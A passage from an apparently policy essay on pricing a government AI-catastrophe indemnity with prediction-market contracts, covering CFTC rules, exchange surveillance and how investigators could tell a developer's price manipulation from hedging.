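The exchange could exclude attacks from the contract, but the price would then leave out part of the risk. If attacks account for a third of a 2% risk, the fair price falls from 2 cents to about 1.33 cents. The government would then collect $133 million for insurance that should cost $200 million, unless it excluded attacks from the insurance too.

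A contract on whether the government *pays a claim* under its AI indemnity might be more likely to be allowed. The June proposal says that a contract on the amount of oil passing through the Strait of Hormuz doesn't involve war, because it settles on a measurement of shipping, even though a war could change the result. A contract on the indemnity would similarly settle on a payment rather than on an attack. But the proposal also says that a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment facilities still work does involve war, so an exchange couldn't be sure which example the agency would follow.

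Other parts of the proposal could count for or against a catastrophe contract. In its favour, insurers could use it as a hedge, and a ban might send trading to less regulated foreign exchanges. The CFTC would be more likely to object if the only people with real insight into an event were forbidden to trade, so barring developers and their staff would add to this concern even though it would reduce another.

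The proposal also describes a trade much like the one a developer would make, in which someone planning an attack could buy "no" contracts to make the danger look smaller and divert attention, as Senators Wyden and Dorgan warned in 2003. A government that wanted a catastrophe market could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking Congress to authorise one in the law that created the indemnity.

### Policing at the end of 2026

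In October, the CFTC proposed adding event contracts to its definition of a swap, a type of derivative (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the aim as confirming that only the CFTC, not the states, can regulate these markets. The agency finished another rule in November that will require exchanges, from January 29, 2027, to collect data on traders' identities and report event contracts under the system used for futures (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make it easier to spot one trader using accounts on several exchanges.

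The CFTC has brought few cases. In April 2026 it charged an American service member with using confidential information about a military operation to bet on contracts related to Maduro. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that the CFTC has largely left policing to the exchanges.

Polymarket has a team of 16 investigators, led by a former FBI official, Shana Bautista. She told NPR that its election surveillance system produces hundreds of alerts a day. She described one pattern in which several new accounts trade in short bursts from the same device. By late October, Polymarket had investigated dozens of election bets and referred at least two cases to the CFTC, according to a person familiar with them.

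These methods would catch a careless developer that opened five accounts on one laptop. They would be less useful against a developer that paid a hedge fund to sell, because the fund would have its own staff, money and trading history. Kalshi blocks campaign workers from election markets by checking their names against federal records, but at least one worker told NPR that they had got around the block. There is no equivalent public list of everyone who works for or invests in AI developers. The government could require developers to supply such a list as a condition of cover, although it wouldn't include a paid proxy.

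Offshore markets are another gap. Polymarket's international exchange is essentially unregulated, and people can trade there anonymously with cryptocurrency, though Bautista said her team has always been able to potentially identify who was behind the accounts it investigated. The CFTC's case against the service member shows that the agency will pursue an American who trades on an unregistered platform, but a foreign proxy would be harder to reach.

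A government couldn't avoid offshore manipulation just by using the price on a regulated American exchange. If a developer pushed the offshore price down to 1 cent, other traders could buy there and sell at 2 cents in America, which would lower the American price too. These traders would be profiting honestly from the difference, so investigators on the American exchange would find nothing wrong with their trades.

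Play-money markets such as Manifold avoid some of the legal obstacles to listing a contract, but they would be a bad basis for a premium because a few dollars can move their prices. They could still help reveal manipulation on real-money exchanges. If the price on a real-money exchange fell by half and Manifold's price didn't, officials would have a reason to look at who was selling.

### Why heavy selling isn't a hedge

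Companies often defend suspicious trades as hedging. A developer that sells catastrophe contracts can't easily use this defense. A catastrophe would already hurt the developer, so it would hedge by buying contracts that pay out if one happens. Selling them would increase its losses in a catastrophe.

Some traders have innocent reasons to sell. A developer might be reducing its hedge because it bought too many contracts earlier, so investigators should look at its total position instead of individual trades. An investor who has bet against AI companies' shares might profit from a catastrophe and could sell contracts as a hedge. Dealers sell to anyone who wants to buy, though they usually try to buy back what they have sold.

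The other innocent explanation is that the seller honestly thinks the danger is tiny. Internal documents could test this. If a company's own risk assessment put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% while its traders were selling at 1 cent, the company would struggle to argue that it had thought the price too high.

The way it sold would also help show whether it was trying to move the price. An honest seller wants to get as much as possible for her contracts. In the order book described at the start, selling 300,000 contracts at once brought in $4,900. Waiting to sell them all at 1.9 cents would have brought in $5,700, if enough buyers had come. Someone who repeatedly gives up money like this may want the price to fall.

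Even if a seller believes a catastrophe is impossible, selling contracts on it at 1 cent isn't a good investment. If she could earn 5% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest on her collateral, she would need to sell one-year contracts for at least about 4.8 cents to make holding them to the end worthwhile. A large seller at 1 cent would therefore need another explanation, such as expecting to buy the contracts back soon at a lower price.

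Selling at 1 cent is no longer a clue to manipulation if collateral earns a market rate of interest. Honest sceptics could then afford to sell at that price too, so a developer's trades would look much more like theirs.
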